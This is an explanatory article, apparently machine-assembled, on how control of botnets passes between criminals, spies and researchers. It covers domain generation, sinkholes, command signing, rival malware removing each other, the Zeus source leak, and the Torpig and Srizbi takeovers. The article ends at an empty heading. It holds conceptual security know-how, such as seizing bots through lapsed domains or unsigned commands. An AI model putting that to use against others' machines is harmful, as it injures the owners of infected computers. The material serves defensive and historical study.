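# Rival criminals, botnet takeovers and the reuse of abandoned malware infrastructure

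## What it means to own a botnet

A botnet is a network of computers, phones, routers or other connected devices infected with malicious software that lets someone control them remotely, usually without their owners' knowledge. Each infected device is a bot. The operator is whoever can send commands that the bots will carry out. Most operators are criminals, though some are spies. Criminals use botnets to send spam, steal banking passwords and knock websites offline with floods of traffic. The word dates from the days of Internet Relay Chat, a text-chat system in which operators typed commands into a channel that their bots had joined.

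Control of a botnet can pass from one operator to another. Since 2004, rival gangs have deleted each other's malware, outsiders have seized the channels that carry commands, spies have bought abandoned domain names, and leaked source code has given a single program many operators. These episodes help show whether self-spreading software stays independent, becomes someone else's property, or dies out once its operator is gone. Legally, an infected laptop still belongs to the person who paid for it, so owning a botnet means having the power to command it. Who can have that power depends on fairly simple technical mechanisms.

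### How a bot gets its orders

Some malware cannot copy itself to new machines. Pushdo, a program that installs spam software, relied on other malware to put it on victims' computers, according to Dittrich in *So You Want to Take Over a Botnet*. But a worm copies itself to new machines without its operator's help. One variant of PlugX, a spying tool popular with groups linked to the Chinese state, spreads on USB sticks. It leaves a shortcut on the stick, and when someone clicks the shortcut, PlugX copies itself to the computer and sets itself to start again after a reboot. It then checks every 30 seconds for another stick to infect, as SecurityWeek described in *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses*.

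A new bot then has to contact its operator. Home routers and office firewalls usually block incoming connections, so the bot has to connect out, and in a central botnet it connects to a server. The malware may contain the server's numerical address or a control domain, an internet name that the bot looks up to find the server's current address. A control domain is more convenient for the operator because, if police seize the server, the operator can rent another and point the same name at it. But an operator who stops paying for the name loses it, and after a grace period anyone can register it.

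A peer-to-peer botnet has no central server for police to seize. Each bot keeps a list of other bots' addresses and contacts these neighbours at intervals. The operator gives an order to a few bots, and it spreads from neighbour to neighbour. Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues analysed twelve variants of peer-to-peer malware in *SoK* and found that Waledac bots contacted their neighbours every 30 seconds and Sality bots every 40 minutes. But bots cannot verify who their neighbours are, so an outsider who learns the protocol can join. Many botnets mix the two designs, using peers to spread orders and servers to collect stolen data.

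### Domain generation and sinkholes

Operators were losing control domains to blocklists and seizures, and from about 2006 some responded with domain generation. The malware contains a formula instead of a fixed domain name, and every bot uses it to compute the same list of names. The operator uses the same formula, registers one name on the list and can drop it soon after. *From Throw-Away Traffic to Bots* (Antonakakis, Perdisci and colleagues, 2012) attributes the change to the slowness of blocklists, which defenders often update by hand after someone discovers a malicious name.

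One common formula is the linear congruential generator, Xₙ₊₁ = (a·Xₙ + c) mod m, which multiplies a number by a, adds c and keeps the remainder after division by m as the next number. Take a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, and start from the day of the month. On the 7th the sequence runs 6, 1, 8, which spells "gbi" if a counts as 0, b as 1 and so on. On the 8th it runs 11, 10, 5, or "lkf". Real formulas use far larger numbers. In one Pushdo variant that Plohmann (2015) described in *DGArchive*, ten numbers give the ten letters of a name such as "xirgbebore", and an eleventh picks one of five endings, such as .com or .ru.

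The domain names a bot generates depend on starting values, or seeds. In 22 of the 40 variants and families that Plohmann compared, the names changed predictably with the date, and in 16 the list did not depend on the date. An analyst who extracts the formula and seeds from a captured bot can therefore compute next month's names today and register or block them. Two families mixed in facts that nobody knows beforehand, and trending topics on Twitter have been used for this purpose. By 2023, 99 domain-generating families were known, according to *Open SESAME* (2023).

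Even when defenders can predict the domain names a botnet will use, the operator has the advantage, because the operator needs only one name and the defender has to deny all of them. The peer-to-peer version of the banking malware Zeus used domain generation as a backup. A bot that had gone seven days without an update and could reach none of its built-in addresses turned to a list of 1,000 names that changed every week. A defender would have to deny the operator 52,000 names a year.

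A sinkhole is a server run by researchers or police that bots contact instead of the operator's. If a botnet is centrally controlled, a defender can take over its control domain and point it at the sinkhole. In a peer-to-peer botnet, the defender has to replace the real neighbours in the bots' lists with the sinkhole's address. Rossow and colleagues did this with a prototype against ZeroAccess, a malware downloader. Sality was resistant because its bots score their neighbours on past behaviour and do not overwrite those with high scores.

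### The signature check

Bots that call a sinkhole will take in whatever it sends. Whether they act on it depends on one piece of arithmetic.

To keep outsiders from issuing commands, an operator makes a pair of keys, puts the public key (the numbers n and e) in every copy of the malware and keeps the secret key, d. To issue a command, the operator reduces its text to a number h (a hash, which changes if even one letter of the text does) and computes the signature s = hᵈ mod n. Each bot computes h from the text it received and carries out the command only if sᵉ mod n equals h. With toy values n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, a command whose hash is 4 gets the signature 4⁷ mod 33 = 16, and the bot's check gives 16³ mod 33 = 4. A forger needs d, and finding it requires finding the two primes whose product is n. This is easy for 33, which is 3 × 11, but no known method can do it in useful time for the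 2,048-bit numbers, over 600 digits long, in Zeus, Kelihos and the later version of Sality.

Encrypting commands protects a botnet much less than signing them does, though the two are often confused. A bot has to decrypt its own orders, so the malware contains the means to do it, and an analyst can extract them. Eleven of the twelve variants that Rossow and colleagues studied encrypted their traffic, but the researchers did not count this as a defence against disruption. They did count signing, which nine of the variants used, as real security. Storm, Waledac and Miner did not sign their commands, and researchers showed in 2008 that anyone could send Storm's bots a program of their choice.

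Signing commands does not fully protect a botnet. An old signature stays valid, so an outsider who recorded a command can send it again later unless commands carry a one-time number that bots check. Nugache, Zeus and the first version of ZeroAccess had no such number. If a replayed command tells bots to fetch a program from an address that has since lapsed, and the bots do not check the program's signature, whoever now holds that address can take over the machines. Programming errors can also let outsiders in. Dittrich recounts how researchers in Bonn exploited bugs in the Storm bot to take full control of infected computers without relying on the command channel.

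### Machine, channel and code

The machine, the command channel and the source code can each change hands without the others.

Rivals fight over machines by eviction, in which one group's malware removes another's. The winner has to infect each machine separately, gaining one bot at a time. Eviction is optional, since several infections can share a computer. Pushdo, for example, has been found alongside Storm, Srizbi and Rustock.

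Someone who gains the power to command bots that another group infected has carried out a takeover. Taking over the command channel takes far less work per bot than breaking into each machine, because the new controller gains all the bots at once. Where commands are signed, controlling the bots requires both a route to them and the secret key, which different people can end up holding.

Someone who steals malware source code gets a copy but no bots, and the author still has the original. The theft does increase the number of people who could run a botnet with that code. Each user of the older, centralized version of Zeus could run a separate botnet, so "Zeus" referred to many networks with different operators, while the peer-to-peer version formed a single botnet.

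### One thousand bots and a lapsed domain

Suppose 1,000 bots look up the same control domain once an hour. The operator goes to prison, nobody renews the domain, and a stranger registers it for $20 and points it at a rented server. Within about an hour, all 1,000 bots have contacted that server, though nothing on the infected machines has changed and their owners haven't noticed anything.

The stranger can immediately make a rough count of the infected machines and see from their addresses which countries and companies they are in. If commands are unsigned, the stranger can also make all 1,000 machines send spam, install a password stealer, or delete the malware. A shrewd thief would first replace the malware with a version that looks up a different domain name and accepts only commands signed with the thief's own key, because otherwise someone else could take over the machines in the same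 way.

If commands are signed, a stranger who spends the same $20 on the domain name can count the bots but not control them. The bots contact the stranger's server but ignore its orders because the signatures do not match. The old operator still has the signing key but can no longer reach the bots through that name. As long as the bots have no other route, neither can run the botnet alone. If the bots have a reserve of generated names, like that of Zeus, the operator can regain control by registering one of them.

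*Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) describes a real case of the unsigned kind. In September 2023 the two researchers, from the security company Sekoia, acquired for $7 the IP address to which the USB variant of PlugX reported, and were soon receiving about 1,000 requests a second. PlugX encrypts its traffic, but half of the key is in the malware and the other half comes from the server, which they now controlled. They could have made any infected computer delete the malware with a single web response, identical for every computer. They did not consider it their place to do so, and proposed that national authorities decide for the computers in their own countries.

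*Backdooring Your Backdoors*, from the security company watchTowr, describes a similar takeover using domain names. Researchers registered more than 40 lapsed domains at about $20 each and received requests from over 4,000 hacked web servers. These servers were not quite bots, but intruders could run commands on them through pages they had left there, called web shells. The people who wrote the shells had hidden code in them that reported each shell's location, and sometimes its password, to their own domains, so whoever held those domains could find the shells. watchTowr's server only logged the requests, and the company handed the domains to the Shadowserver Foundation, which turned them into sinkholes.

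Less scrupulous people could also buy lapsed control domains. ThaiCERT's *Threat Actors Found Buying Expired Domains to Use as Infrastructure for Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that about 65,000 previously used domain names were registered each day in the first half of 2026, 20 percent of all new registrations. The attackers it warns about want an old name's good reputation, but anyone who buys a lapsed control domain also gets the bots, perhaps without knowing it.

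### Spreading by itself and obeying nobody

A worm whose operator has left can keep spreading and still be open to someone else's control. PlugX went on copying itself from one USB stick to another after its operators abandoned their server. SecurityWeek relays Sekoia's guess that they left because the worm had spread out of control and they could not manage so many infected computers through that server. The worm would still have carried out any order from the first person to pay $7 for the server's IP address.

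A botnet's ability to spread is separate from its operator's ability to control it. Spreading depends on the malware's code, while control depends on the command channel and the signature check. Pushdo could not spread by itself but followed its operator's commands, while Conficker and Mozi kept infecting machines after their operators had gone.

A botnet that obeys nobody may simply have no one sending it valid orders, in which case someone could take over as operator. Or it may be impossible for anyone to send them, which requires a sound signature check and a secret key that no longer exists. The two cases look the same from outside. Researchers running a sinkhole can see that no signed command has arrived for a year, but they cannot see whether the key still exists.

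### Four fates of an orphaned botnet

A botnet is orphaned when its bots still run but no operator commands them. Someone may capture it or deliberately destroy it, or it may keep running without orders or slowly die out.

Observers can tell that a botnet has been captured when its bots fetch a program that the old operator never distributed or start reporting to a new address. A new registrant on an old control domain proves little, since the buyer may be a researcher running a sinkhole. When a spy group registered lapsed Andromeda domains, it counted as capture because the group used them to deliver its own tools. The evidence is less clear when bots accept only signed commands. A valid command after a long silence may come from someone who stole or bought the signing key, or equally from the original operator returning after a break.

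The evidence that a botnet is still running without orders is that bots keep contacting a sinkhole month after month while no valid command appears on any channel. The absence of commands is hard to establish. Aimé and Meslay knew of four control servers for the PlugX worm but could establish the state of only one. Showing that the worm is still spreading also requires evidence of new bots, which the sinkhole must be able to tell apart from old bots at new addresses. Over six months Sekoia logged 2.5 million internet addresses, but only 90,000 to 100,000 on any one day. SecurityWeek reported the larger figure as 2.5 million infected hosts, which the count does not support, because home connections change address. Rossow and colleagues found 19 percent of Zeus bots at more than one address within 24 hours, and Dittrich found published estimates for the same botnet that differed by factors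 of a hundred to a thousand.

Deliberate destruction of a botnet can be dated, because calls to the sinkhole drop steeply within days of a removal order and whoever sent the order can document it. Security Affairs reported that French authorities ran such an operation against PlugX and shared the removal tool with partner countries through Europol. Schneier on Security's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025) covers a similar operation in the United States. The end of calls is weak evidence of destruction on its own, because a defender who cuts the links between peer-to-peer bots also silences them but leaves every machine infected. A cleaned computer can also be reinfected by a USB stick that still carries the worm, and PlugX's own deletion command does not clean the stick.

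A botnet can die out slowly as people replace or reinstall infected computers. If a share d of its N bots disappears this way each month, and a share b infects one new machine each, the population becomes N(1 + b − d). Malware that cannot spread has b = 0 once its operator stops installing it. If it lost 5 percent of its bots a month, a hypothetical rate, 1,000 bots would become 540 after a year and about 290 after two. A worm's population shrinks only when d exceeds b, so a worm can keep running for years after its operator has gone. The signs of die-out are a long, smooth fall in the number of distinct bots, no removal order to explain it, and no sign that a rival's malware has taken their place. If a rival caused the fall, the malware was evicted and the machines still have an owner.

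## 2004 to 2013: Windows malware that removed its rivals, and the Zeus leak

In early March 2004, malware authors began to quarrel publicly over removing each other's programs. Three families of email worm, Netsky, Bagle and MyDoom, were spreading among Windows computers, mostly as attachments that people opened. InternetNews' *New Worms Mean March Madness for IT Pros* quoted an analyst who pointed out that Netsky.D also deleted an entry that two variants of Bagle kept in the registry, the database where Windows stores its settings. The registry lists the programs that start with the computer, so a worm removed from that list does not restart after a reboot. MyDoom's authors responded with MyDoom.G, which Netsky could not disable. In about a week, Bagle's authors released nine new variants and Netsky's author released three, according to a count by the antivirus company Central Command in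 Redmond Channel Partner's *A Battle Royale of Bagle, MyDoom and NetSky* (2004).

The worm writers also traded insults in text hidden inside the worms. Netsky.F contained the line "You are a looser!!!!", according to Enterprise Systems Journal's *Worm Writers One-Up Each Other* (2004). Bagle.J contained the reply "dont ruine our bussiness, wanna start a war ?", reproduced in eWeek (2004). The Register (2004) raised the possibility that the quarrel was a smokescreen. Some of it may have been staged, but the removal code must have had some effect, or there would have been nothing for MyDoom.G to be immune to. It was fair to call Bagle a business, since Gordon's *Lessons from Virus Developers* described its infected machines as a "spam net", used to relay junk mail and find more victims.

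The war ended when German police arrested Netsky's author, Sven Jaschan, who was 18. Three years later, *Malware Evolution* (2007), by the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, still listed his worms among the most widespread in email. Kaspersky's *Virus Top Twenty for March 2007* (2007) showed three Netsky variants moving up the monthly ranking, which also included MyDoom and Bagle variants. The ranking counts copies sent by email, not infected machines, but the presence of all three worms suggests that none had driven the others off the world's computers.

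Worm authors may lose control of their worms even if they are never arrested. Chinese police arrested Li Jun in February 2007 over Fujack, a worm he had written and sold to other criminals, and demanded that he write a program to clean up after it. Kaspersky reported that his program could not restore the infected computers. Bagle's author took more care and gave some variants a stop date. The variant released on 5 July 2004 was due to stop the next day, and one released two weeks later was due to stop in May 2006.

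### Recognising a rival

A removal routine has to tell the rival's files from the thousands of legitimate ones on a computer. The crudest method is to use a list of names. The malware ends any process and deletes any file or registry entry whose name is on the list. Bagle used this method to end Netsky's processes and delete its registry entries.

From late April 2004, Bagle also blocked Netsky without deleting anything. Many worms check whether a copy of themselves is already running, because two copies on one machine interfere with each other. The check uses a mutex, a named marker that one program creates in memory and other programs can see. Bagle created mutexes with the names Netsky used, so when Netsky started, it detected what appeared to be its own marker and quit. This also prevented later Netsky infections for as long as Bagle kept running.

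Lists of names go out of date as soon as a rival changes its names, and MyDoom.G showed how quickly a rival could respond. The operator of SpamThru, a 2006 spam program, used Kaspersky's antivirus software instead of keeping a list. SpamThru downloaded a pirated copy into a hidden folder and disabled the licence check. Ten minutes later it began to scan the computer, skipping its own files, and set any other malware for deletion at the next reboot. Joe Stewart, the SecureWorks researcher who analysed SpamThru, told eWeek that he had never seen this done before (Naraine, 2006, *Spam Trojan Installs Own Anti-Virus Scanner*).

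A rival can also hide. A rootkit is malware that alters Windows so that requests for a list of files or running programs leave the rootkit out. Srizbi, a spam program that appeared in 2007, dealt with this by going around the altered parts. Kasslin and Florio (2007), in *Spam from the kernel*, followed its code step by step:

1. Srizbi reads a clean copy of the Windows kernel, the core of the system, from the disk and takes from it the original addresses of the functions that list files and registry entries.
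2. Using those functions, it goes through every service (a program that Windows runs in the background) in the registry.
3. It computes a checksum, a short number, from each service's name and compares it with four numbers stored in its own code.
4. If a number matches, it unloads that rival's driver and deletes the registry entries that would start it again.

The checksums were meant to hide the names from analysts. Kasslin and Florio noted that in some cases the only way to learn which name Srizbi was looking for was to try many until one produced the right number. The four names belonged to two families of rootkit, Rustock.B and Pandex. The Register's *Malware removes rival rootkits* (2008) describes a version of Pandex that also attacked its rivals, cutting other rootkits' connections to Windows and then installing its own.

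### Why not share the machine?

Two infections can run side by side, so malware writers need a reason to write code that removes a rival. For spammers, the reason is bandwidth. A home connection that uploads one megabit (125 kilobytes) a second can send about twelve 10-kilobyte spam messages a second, and a second spam program running at full speed cuts that to six. Stewart gave this explanation for SpamThru, saying that a competing mass-mailer "really puts a damper on how much spam they can send." The control server he examined had only one to two thousand bots, so the output of each one mattered.

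Spam services also depended on the victims' processors. Srizbi was the part of a spam system called Reactor Mailer that ran on infected computers, and *The Rise and Fall of Reactor Mailer* attributes the system's unprecedented sending rate to those machines' processing power and bandwidth. The paper cites an observation by the security company IronPort that Srizbi stopped sending whenever the user touched the mouse or keyboard. This was probably to keep the owner from noticing a slow connection. A second, less restrained spammer on the same machine would undermine this precaution, because an owner who notices a problem may remove all the malware at once.

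A bank thief has less use for bandwidth and wants exclusive access to the victim's passwords. If two gangs hold the same online banking password, the first to log in takes the money. One gang's malware may also read what the other's has collected. Zeus and SpyEye, two kits for stealing bank logins, both attached themselves to the Windows function that programs use to send web requests. Symantec's *SpyEye Bot versus Zeus Bot* (2010) explained that, on a computer infected with both, SpyEye could therefore capture the requests that Zeus sent to the Zeus server.

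### The spam gangs of 2007

In October 2006 a family of email worms called Warezov appeared, and by the end of the year Kaspersky had counted more than 400 variants. In January 2007 came Zhelatin, better known as the Storm worm because its first emails had subject lines about a deadly storm in Europe. Bagle, which had gone quiet when Warezov appeared, came back the same month. Kaspersky concluded that three groups in different countries were building botnets to sell to the same customers, and wrote that Warezov's and Zhelatin's authors were at war.

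The press presented the 2007 rivalry as a fight over individual computers. ITPro's *Criminal gangs engage in turf war over botnets* reported that the gangs were "forcing each other's viruses off target computers". Kaspersky's analysts had described worms that scanned for competitors and deleted them, but that was in their account of 2004. For 2007 they described something closer to an arms race, with each group sending out more and more variants to infect more machines. Kaspersky (2007), which announced the report, adds that criminal groups were flooding each other's servers with traffic.

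Other researchers saw Storm bots do this to Srizbi. In the summer of 2007 Lawrence Baldwin watched an infected computer in his laboratory take part in an attack on the server from which Srizbi was installed. He tried for a day to get a new copy of Srizbi from the server and failed. The Register's *Rival malware gangs wage turf war* presented the attack as revenge for Srizbi uninstalling Storm. Kasslin and Florio's analysis, published in November, does not support this. None of the four service names that Srizbi acted on belonged to Storm. The file also contained the names of two more drivers from other malware, but the code did not use them. Another version of Srizbi may have removed Storm, or its developers may have planned to add this feature and never finished it.

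### SpyEye against Zeus

Zeus first appeared in 2005. Its author, a programmer who called himself Slavik, sold it for $2,000 to $10,000 as a kit containing a builder program that produces the bot file and a control panel for running the bots. SpyEye went on sale at the end of 2009 for $500. Its author, Aleksandr Panin, a Russian who used the names Gribodemon and Harderman, targeted Zeus's customers. SpyEye 1.0.7, released by early February 2010, had a "Kill Zeus" option that let customers choose, when building a bot, whether it would delete Zeus from the computers it infected.

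Finextra's *Mother of all mergers* describes "Kill Zeus" as a running theme of SpyEye's advertising, and Panin's business partner, Hamza Bendelladj, posted animated adverts calling the kit the "Zeuskiller". Symantec wrote that it had "yet to substantiate" the feature, and a news report on ITBusiness.ca that month qualified the claim with "apparently". Later in the year SonicWall, a security company that analysed the kit, listed Zeus removal among its abilities and dated it to version 1.0.7. In October, Brian Krebs reported on his site Krebs on Security, in *SpyEye v. ZeuS Rivalry Ends in Quiet Merger* (2010), that investigators had found SpyEye searching for Zeus and removing it before installing itself.

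That article was about the end of the rivalry. On 11 October 2010 Panin wrote on a closed criminal forum that he had received the Zeus source code free of charge and would support Slavik's customers on the same terms as before. He added that Slavik had deleted his own copy and was leaving the business. The US Justice Department later dated the handover to November and named Slavik as Evgeniy Bogachev, but in its statement, quoted by Krebs on Security (2016), it wrote that Panin "allegedly" received the code.

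Some criminals suspected that Panin had invented the merger, and a Kaspersky researcher quoted in an article reposted by Vulners found too many conflicting accounts to judge. The software that followed partly supports Panin, because it shows that he had the Zeus code and was using some of it. Screenshots in Krebs on Security's *ZeuS Source Code for Sale. Got $100,000?* (2011) showed that in early 2011 customers could run their bots from either a Zeus or a SpyEye control panel. Trend Micro researchers examined a test version and found some lines of Zeus code in it, though well under half, according to Dark Reading's *Zeus-SpyEye Merger Advances*.

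Panin's claim that Slavik had retired was false. Krebs on Security reported in 2015 that Slavik staged his exit and then secretly built GameOver Zeus, a peer-to-peer version of the malware, for a small group of his own. Krebs's sources also believed that Slavik might have sold the Zeus code separately while Panin was announcing himself as Slavik's successor.

### From $100,000 to nothing

In February 2011 a seller with a good reputation on a criminal forum offered the source code of the latest Zeus for $100,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zeus source code* reported that the price had fallen to $5,000 within a few weeks. Parts of the code then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, and in May all of it was free. Peter Kruse, of the Danish security company CSIS, compiled it and found that it worked. According to The Register's *Source code leaked for pricey ZeuS crimeware kit* (2011),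 he said complete copies were available in at least three places, so nobody could take them back.

Nobody has shown who leaked the Zeus source code. Krebs thought the most likely leaker was Bendelladj, who had cracked Panin's own kit, given it away, and fallen out with him over it. That is a guess based on Bendelladj's character. Each sale had also given another person a copy, and any buyer who no longer expected to resell the code had little to lose by publishing it.

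Malware source code had leaked before, sometimes on purpose. A Bagle variant of July 2004 left a copy of its source code on every computer it infected. Gordon wrote that the usual explanation was that the author wanted the code on so many machines that possessing it would prove little in court. He found no variant that anyone else had built from it by the end of August. Kaspersky did find a descendant of MyDoom, tracing Warezov to the source code of the first version.

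The Zeus leak gave anyone who could compile the code a finished commercial product, and criminals soon sold new kits based on it under other names. The best known are ICE IX, from 2011, and Citadel, which followed within a year. MalwareTech's *KINS Source Code Leaked* (2013) describes another banking kit, KINS, whose sellers had modified Zeus and added a bootkit, a component that loads before Windows does. The bootkit came from the source of Carberp, another banking program, which had leaked earlier in 2013. MalwareTech recognised it by file names that matched the Carberp archive. By October 2013 the KINS source was public too, after its owners had sold it widely.

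Imitators could rename and sell the whole leaked Zeus kit, whereas KINS used leaked Carberp code as a component added to a program that already worked. One reason for the difference may be that anyone who wanted a complete banking kit in 2013 could already get Zeus for free.

GameOver, the peer-to-peer version of Zeus, came from the Zeus author's own copy of the code, though it is often listed as a descendant of the leak. CERT Polska (2013), the Polish computer emergency team, called it a spin-off of the leaked code, which was a reasonable inference at the time. *Gameover Zeus* (Sandee, Werner and Peterson, 2015) places two private lines of Zeus, Murofet and Licat, between the commercial kits and GameOver, and dates them from September 2010, eight months before the leak. *Backgrounds on the Badguys and the Backends* (Peterson, Sandee and Werner, 2015), by the same three researchers, who worked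 for the FBI and two security companies, adds that the GameOver group had been active for well over five years by August 2015. That puts its start before Slavik's supposed retirement.

### What the buyers did not get

Suppose a thief downloads the Zeus source in May 2011, builds a bot and infects 500 computers. They report to the server whose address the thief put into the builder. A computer that one of Slavik's customers infected in 2010 still holds that customer's server address and keeps reporting there.

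Ordinary sales also left buyers in control of their own botnets. Panin sold SpyEye for between $1,000 and $8,500 to at least 150 clients, who then set up their own control servers, according to the US Department of Justice (2014). One client, known as Soldier, reportedly made over $3.2 million in six months. Soldier kept that money, and Panin received only the price of the kit.

In September 2010 the researcher Billy Rios published a vulnerability that let outsiders seize botnets built with the Zeus kit. Every customer's botnet had the flaw because every customer had bought the same program. The later leak of the full Zeus source code let anyone search it for more such flaws.

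The other was a trap that SpyEye's author, Panin, claimed to have set. When other criminals cracked the kit's copy protection in 2010, he replied on a Russian forum that the cracked version contained a hidden backdoor, which he had now switched on. "Thank you, rogue, for the completion of my botnet," he wrote. If he was telling the truth, everyone who used the pirated kit had been infecting computers for him. But he also had good reason to lie, because the story would scare people into paying for the kit. Krebs reported the claim, and there is no evidence that Panin took over any machines this way.

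Leaked and cracked kits could also outlast the people who sold them. eWeek's *SpyEye Trojan Code Leak Likely to Promote Rapid Proliferation* (2011) reported a warning that SpyEye would become more common after a researcher cracked its builder, which had sold for up to $10,000. The Justice Department said SpyEye peaked from 2009 to 2011 but still compromised over 10,000 bank accounts in 2013 alone. A judge in Atlanta sentenced Panin to nine and a half years in 2016 and Bendelladj to fifteen. Old code can also return after a long absence. Virus Bulletin's *Srizbi kernel-mode spambot reappears as Pitou* (2014) reported that F-Secure's researchers believed a spam program they called Pitou was a revival of Srizbi. They gave it a new name because so much of the code had changed.

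### How often did anyone measure it?

The evidence that malware removed its rivals depends less on sellers' advertising than the SpyEye case suggests. Analysts examined Netsky, Bagle, SpamThru, Srizbi and Pandex and described what each did to its rivals. SpyEye's removal feature was advertised first and confirmed within the year. The evidence is weaker for the gangs of 2007, because a magazine attributed the behaviour of one set of worms to another, and for the claim that Srizbi removed Storm.

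All of this evidence concerns what the code could do on a computer where both programs were present, not how often that happened. None of these analysts reported how many machines had passed from one gang to another. SpyEye's customers may have left "Kill Zeus" switched off, and Srizbi's list of four names would have missed any version of Rustock or Pandex that used a different name.

The nearest thing to a measurement of how often SpyEye removed Zeus is a count by the security company RSA, which Finextra published in late 2010. It found one new SpyEye server for every two new Zeus servers. The count shows that SpyEye was selling well, but it doesn't measure removals, because a criminal who used SpyEye only to infect fresh computers would also add a server. The security company Seculert also found control servers that hosted both kits, so some customers used both.

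Measuring how often SpyEye replaced Zeus would require examining the same computers twice, to find those that had Zeus the first time and only SpyEye the second. This is hard to do with a sinkhole because infected machines change addresses, and a machine that stops reporting may be switched off. Researchers did record rival malware coexisting on computers that Pushdo shared with three competing spam programs.

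## 2007 to 2014: Taking over botnets through their command channels

Malware that deletes its rivals takes over computers one at a time, but in January 2009 eight researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, took control of about 180,000 at once by buying a few domain names. The computers were infected with Torpig, a program that stole bank logins and card numbers, and the researchers controlled the botnet for ten days. *Your Botnet is My Botnet* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2009) describes how they got in, what the infected machines sent them and how they lost control.

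### Ten days inside Torpig

Torpig infections had two layers. The lower one, Mebroot, was a rootkit that overwrote the part of the hard disk that a computer reads before it starts Windows. Mebroot did no harm by itself, but every two hours it contacted its own server and installed any modules available there. Torpig was a set of three such modules, and it uploaded stolen data to a different server every 20 minutes. The layers therefore had separate command channels, and the researchers took over only Torpig's.

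Torpig used domain generation to find its command server. Each week every bot computed the same new name and tried it with .com, .net and .biz in turn. If no valid server answered, the bot tried a name that changed daily, then three names from its configuration file. It accepted the first server that replied in the right format. Because the server did not sign its replies, anyone who had worked out the format could impersonate the operators.

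The operators usually registered the week's .com name, and sometimes the .net name as a spare, but tended not to do so far ahead. The researchers found that the names for the three weeks from 25 January to 15 February were available, and registered the .com and .net versions. This cost no more than $60, at the $5 to $10 a name they quote. They rented servers from two hosting companies known for ignoring complaints, because a researcher's control server looks just like a criminal's to anyone who reports it. After a complaint, the researchers temporarily lost the .com name on 31 January, and the bots switched to the .net name.

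Over the ten days, 182,800 infected machines reported to the researchers and sent them almost 70 gigabytes of data, including logins for 8,310 accounts at 410 financial institutions and 1,660 card numbers. In *Analysis of a Botnet Takeover*, Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues (2011) valued these accounts and cards at between $83,000 and $8.3 million. The range is wide because Symantec's estimates of underground prices ran from $10 to $1,000 for a single bank account. The machines used 1.2 million internet addresses between them, and one changed its address 694 times, so counting addresses would have overstated the botnet's size nearly sevenfold.

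Torpig's server could send each bot a configuration file that set its backup servers and the bank websites it would tamper with, but the researchers only ever sent a plain acknowledgement. They had considered sending a blank file, which might have stopped the bots from tampering with bank pages, but feared what it might do to a computer in a place such as a hospital. They rejected an uninstall command for similar reasons. They had to send some valid reply, because bots that got none would have gone on to the .biz names, which the criminals had already registered.

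On 4 February Mebroot's controllers sent out a new version of Torpig with a different formula for its domain names, and the bots went back to them. In his lecture slides *How to Steal a Botnet and What Can Happen When You Do*, Kemmerer (2013) said the biggest question was why this had taken them ten days. The operators never had to fight over the domain names because they could still update Torpig through Mebroot. A thief in the researchers' place could have emptied bank accounts and named his own backup servers, but he would probably have lost the bots at the same update.

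The takeover did little damage to Torpig. In November 2009 about 50,000 infected machines were online at any one time, roughly as many as during the takeover. Several months after the takeover, Torpig adopted Mebroot's stronger encryption, which made its server harder to imitate. Stone-Gross and colleagues could not tell whether the change was a response to their experiment or a routine update.

The same method would have cost far more against other botnets. Newer variants of the Conficker worm generated 50,000 domain names a day, and the Santa Barbara researchers estimated that registering them all would cost $91.3 million to $182.5 million a year.

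### Srizbi after McColo

Two months before the Torpig takeover, defenders had tried the same method on Srizbi, the spam program that removed Rustock and Pandex, but had run out of money. Srizbi's servers were hosted by McColo, a company that kept its customers online regardless of complaints. On 11 November 2008 the two companies that connected McColo to the internet cut it off. Spam fell by 50 to 75 percent that day, according to reports cited by Sophos. The shutdown left the infected computers untouched, and a week later the security company FireEye (2008) counted more than 450,000 internet addresses still trying to reach Srizbi's disconnected servers.

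Rustock's servers were at McColo too. Joe Stewart told Computerwoche that its bots had no fallback and that its operators seemed to have lost them, but the operators recovered some when a Swedish provider, TeliaSonera, briefly reconnected McColo. Before TeliaSonera withdrew, they told those bots to use a server in Russia instead, Keizer (2008) reported in *Massive botnet returns from the dead, starts spamming*.

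Srizbi had a fallback, a set of generated domain names that changed every three days. FireEye extracted the formula and registered a couple of hundred names before the operators could, then decided it could not afford to go on. The operators registered the five names for the next cycle. Late on 25 November the bots connected to new servers in Estonia, which sent them a new version of Srizbi containing the servers' addresses and then ordered them to send spam in Russian. The Register's *Srizbi spam botnet in failed resurrection* (2008) reported that about 100,000 machines could reach the servers, which went offline after some 13 hours. One server in Frankfurt was still running.

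Longer measurements only partly support the word "failed". Srizbi's own network driver opened connections in an unusual way, so researchers could recognise its bots in ordinary traffic records. *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet* (Mori, Esquivel and colleagues, 2009) identified them in records from the United States and Japan. The older version of Srizbi disappeared on the day McColo went offline and never returned. A newer version, first seen in late October, stopped at the same time, came back about two weeks later and was still sending spam the following spring.

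The returning botnet was much weaker. Srizbi sent 30 to 45 percent of the spam reaching a company in Tokyo each month from April to July 2008, but only 2 to 8 percent from January to March 2009. Microsoft added Srizbi to its malware removal tool in February 2009, which may explain part of the later decline. Machines that dropped out of the count may still have been infected, because a count based on connections to mail servers misses orphaned spam bots, which send no spam.

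The share of Srizbi that the operators recovered depends on how big the botnet had been. Mori and colleagues estimated its size by comparing the bots seen at the Tokyo company and the University of Wisconsin. They multiplied the numbers seen at the two places and divided by the number seen at both, so 1,000 bots at one, 2,000 at the other and 100 at both would give an estimate of about 20,000. For April 2008 the method gave 210,000 to 275,000 Srizbi bots a day. It assumes that a bot which mails one place is no more likely than any other bot to mail the second. If it is more likely, the estimate is too low. Stewart's figure for the same month was 315,000. The 100,000 machines that could reach Estonia were therefore perhaps a third to a half of the botnet, or less if FireEye's 450,000 addresses were nearly all separate machines.

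The spammers lost little, because many of them rented bots from the botnet's owners. Sophos saw botnets that did not depend on McColo suddenly send much more spam. The owners bore the loss and tried to rebuild. By December, *Mega-D Botnet on the Comeback* (Hines, 2008) was reporting on efforts to restore another spam botnet, Mega-D.

FireEye had more success against Mega-D in 2009 than it had against Srizbi. According to Computerwoche, Mega-D's bots carried a list of spare domain names for the operators to register if they lost the others. FireEye and the registrars claimed the spare names and pointed them to sinkholes. Because the list was fixed, defenders had to buy the names only once, whereas Srizbi's formula required them to buy new ones every three days.

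### A botnet as a graph

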